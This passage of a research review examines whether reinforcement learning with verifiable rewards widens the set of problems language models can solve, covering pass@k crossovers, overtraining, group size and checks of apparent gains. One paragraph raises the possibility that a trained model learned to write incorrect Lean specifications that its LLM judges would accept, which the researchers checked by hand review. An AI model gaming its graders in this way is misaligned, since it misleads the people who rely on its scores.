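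Chen and colleagues also counted the problems that the trained model could solve but the 7B starting model had failed in all 64 attempts. There were 30 on LiveCodeBench V5, 23 on V6 and three on AIME 2024. The starting model would solve some of these if given more attempts, because 64 failures are consistent with a pass rate of almost 5%, but chance can't explain the trained model's ten-point lead at 1,024 attempts.

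This contradicts Yue and colleagues' result for programming, and the length of training may be one reason. The 7B programming model they tested had trained for 832 steps, while AceReason-Nemotron's first stage alone took more than 1,000. ProRL, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, makes this argument directly and reports that training for long enough expands the set of problems a model can solve.

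Later tests give ProRL mixed support. Shan Yang examined a second version, trained for 3,000 steps, and found three problems that it solved in at least half of its attempts but that its starting model failed in all eight. No problems showed the reverse pattern. Across 16 trained models, however, the number of training steps had almost no correlation with this kind of gain.

### When a crossover is more than noise

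Both sides had assumed that the curves really cross. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the crossings were larger than chance would produce. Estimates at different k, such as pass@63 and pass@64, come from the same rollouts, so they are wrong in the same direction. Separate error bars at each k therefore can't establish that two curves cross. Chen Yang instead calculated a confidence band for the difference between the curves across all k, and counted a crossover only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one.

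Of nine released models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for the number of models tested. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used as their main evidence.

Token limits can also hide a crossover. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the starting model of DeepScaleR-1.5B hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for the trained model, and the curves didn't cross. At 16,000 tokens they crossed, but not clearly enough to rule out chance. At 32,000, the starting model hit the limit in only 5.6% of its attempts, and the crossover was statistically clear.

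Chen Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems not in DeepScaleR's training set, with 128 attempts each and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. DeepScaleR-1.5B fell behind its starting model somewhere between 11 and 61 attempts, and ProRL-1.5B somewhere between 12 and 63. Two 7B models, one of them AceReason-Nemotron, showed no clear loss. In separate training runs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, four versions of GRPO all fell behind at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

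Some crossovers are therefore real, at least for small models. Training did more than make easy problems easier and hard problems harder, since problems with the same starting pass rate could end up with very different ones. The model that ProRL started from solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. The results were almost the same in each half of the attempts, so luck can't explain the difference.

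Training can lower pass@k while raising the average pass rate if it improves some problems and worsens others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. With 256 attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving each one at least once. If training raises one pass rate to 7% and lowers the other to zero, the average pass rate more than triples, but pass@256 falls from 92% to about 50%.

Chen Yang found roughly this pattern among problems the starting model had solved just once in 128 to 256 attempts. Hard problems improved on average, and among those the model still solved at least once after training, pass rates rose by a median factor of two to seven, depending on the model. The whole loss at large k came from the problems that dropped to no successes, about 2% to 3% of all those the starting model had solved.

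On these lost problems, the trained model almost always finished its response but kept giving the same wrong answer, often the starting model's most common mistake. It still failed on most of these problems when the prompt included up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the starting model. Errors in the answer key, like the one in the pill problem above, may explain some of these cases.

### Problems gained early and lost late

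*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* describes when a model gains and loses the ability to solve problems during training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data and repeatedly tested it on problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training. Over the rest of the run, the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of previously solvable problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

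The paper attributes the losses to overtraining. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so further updates on that problem can't raise pass@256. They can still narrow the model's range of solutions, and it may lose the ability to solve other problems. By the end of the run, problems with at least seven successes in eight attempts made up 64.3% of the training weight, up from 16.0%.

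The paper's remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by how much a small rise in its pass rate should raise pass@k. The weight depends on m, the number of successes among n rollouts, and averages over the pass rates that could have produced them:

weight = k × ∏ (n − m + j)/(n + 1 + j), for j from 1 to k − 1

The main experiments use n = 8 and k = 16. A problem with no successes then gets a weight of 6.0. One success gives 2.1, two give 0.66 and three give 0.19. Problems with four or more fall below a cut-off and contribute nothing. Failures count as −1, so problems with no successes still produce an update, and a correct rollout counts for only 0.3. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within 256 attempts:

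| Test | Starting model | Standard training | Boundary gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The method also kept most of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy, which rose from 24.4% to 37.1% on Minerva. Much of the usual loss therefore comes from the training recipe. Evidence of a net gain over the starting model is weaker, since the increase on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30.

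### How groups miss rare solutions

Group size also affects how much a model loses. Suppose a problem has a pass rate of μ, which includes a probability τ of solving it by some rare method. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate the chance that a group of N rollouts contains both right and wrong answers but no example of the rare method:

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

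In such a group, training reinforces the common method at the expense of the rare one. Very small groups often produce no update at all, and very large ones usually include the rare method, so the risk is greatest in between. The second column below gives this chance for μ = 50% and τ = 2%. The other columns give Plyusov and colleagues' average results on six mathematics tests after they trained Qwen2.5-7B with each group size:

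| Group size | Chance of missing the rare method | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| 2 | 48% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 81% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 84% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 72% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 52% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

A researcher who used groups of two would conclude that training had extended what the model could solve, while one who used groups of eight would conclude the opposite. The results follow the same curve as the formula, but this is partly a coincidence, because the most harmful group size depends on the probabilities chosen for the example.

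A model that loses a rare method can still solve problems where the common method works, but not problems that need the rare one, as happened when Nguyen and colleagues' models stopped writing code. Plyusov and colleagues trained a model on mazes where only one path counted as correct, so there were no alternative solutions to lose. Pass@k still fell during training, so the model must have lost the ability to solve some problems.

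Their remedy multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − share correct)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5. A group with one success in eight keeps 94% of its usual weight, and one with seven keeps 35%. On mathematics, the average improved for all three models and all three algorithms they tested. For Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO in groups of eight, success within 256 attempts rose from 64.1% to 70.3%, which matched plain GRPO with groups of 32 but was no better than the starting model's 70.5%.

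### Checking individual successes

Counting newly solved problems is unreliable unless someone checks them. Shan Yang checked them for the 20 released models described earlier. Yang's score that corrects for lucky successes, called reach, rose by at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

Most apparent discoveries in physics did not survive a closer look. For trained models from four of the starting models, Shan Yang examined 121 cases in which only the trained model had solved a problem:

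- The starting model solved 87 of them when it had 56 more attempts.
- Another 22 no longer counted as wins for the trained model alone when both models tried again.
- In nine cases, the answers differed only in form.
- Three were real differences in physics.

A separate check of 23 cases, without extra attempts, found two more, bringing the total to five. ProRL's second version accounted for two of the five. Shan Yang also looked for the steps that made the trained models' solutions work. In a random sample, a human reviewer confirmed ten steps that the starting model's failed solution lacked, and nine of them appeared in the starting model's other attempts.

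Two design choices keep reach low. The main physics set left out problems that one 8B model never solved, although a harder set without this filter gave similar results. Reach also excludes every problem on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once. Counting those problems as unsolved would raise the reach of ProRL's second version to 6.7 points at its training limit of 8,000 tokens, but almost all the other models would stay below two points.

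### Larger gains in programming

Two studies from 2026 found clearer gains on programming tasks. In *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), researchers first further trained Granite-3.3, an 8B model from IBM, on about 27 billion tokens of selected text, much of it mathematics, code and science. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on a mixture that included roughly 12,000 programming problems the model had failed in all 16 attempts. The pass rate on those problems rose steadily during training. Regression to the mean can't explain the steady rise, because it would have appeared at the first new measurement. However, 16 failures are only weak evidence that the model couldn't already solve a problem.

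The same study shows how much a ceiling depends on the starting model. When Runwal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Granite-3.3 without the extra stage, its AIME scores stayed near zero. The extra stage alone raised the model's AIME 2024 score to 37%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 40%.

In *AuxSpec*, published in November, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report the most one-sided count of problems solved only before or only after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to read a programming problem and write a formal specification for it in Lean, first by fine-tuning it on about 19,500 examples and then by reinforcement learning on 13,637 other tasks. With 256 attempts at each of 300 held-out problems, the model solved 33 only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. After reinforcement learning, it solved 88.2% of the problems within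 eight attempts, more than the 85.7% it had solved within 256 attempts before.

Neither chance nor greater reliability on problems the fine-tuned model could already solve can explain a split of 33 to one. But the result doesn't show what plain RLVR can do, because the six-stage reward gave partial credit for specifications that compiled or passed further checks, and training included practice in repairing failed attempts. In 37% of the groups for this task, no rollout passed every check, but in most of those groups the partial credit still varied enough to produce an update.

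The checks relied partly on other language models as judges, so the trained model might have learned to write incorrect specifications that those judges would accept. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 accepted specifications by hand and confirmed 90. On a separate benchmark that scores specifications against human-written ones, single-attempt success rose from 57.3% to 91.9%, so most of the improvement appears genuine.

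### What might explain the disagreement

The gains were largest on tasks where correct answers are hard to guess. Writing specifications in Lean was also unfamiliar to Qwen3.8-27B, which solved only 14.3% of the test problems within four attempts before any of this training. The studies that found losses or very small gains mostly used mathematics and physics, and many of their starting models had already been trained heavily on mathematics. Training may add more when a model has the necessary skills but has rarely combined them for the task.

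The studies also differ in their rewards, group sizes, length of training and token limits, so this explanation remains untested. One direct test would be to train a model on Lean specifications with only a right-or-wrong reward, then count the problems it has become able to solve within 256 attempts and those it no longer can.

The effect of model size is also an open question. Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion. In Chen Yang's tests with long answers, the 1.5B models got worse at large k after training, but the 7B models didn't. Shan Yang found that most models with at least 7 billion parameters could solve slightly more problems after training, though part of the difference came from the form of the answers. Frontier systems now prove long-open conjectures, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build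 scientific understanding* (October 2026), but these proofs don't show which part of training produced that ability.
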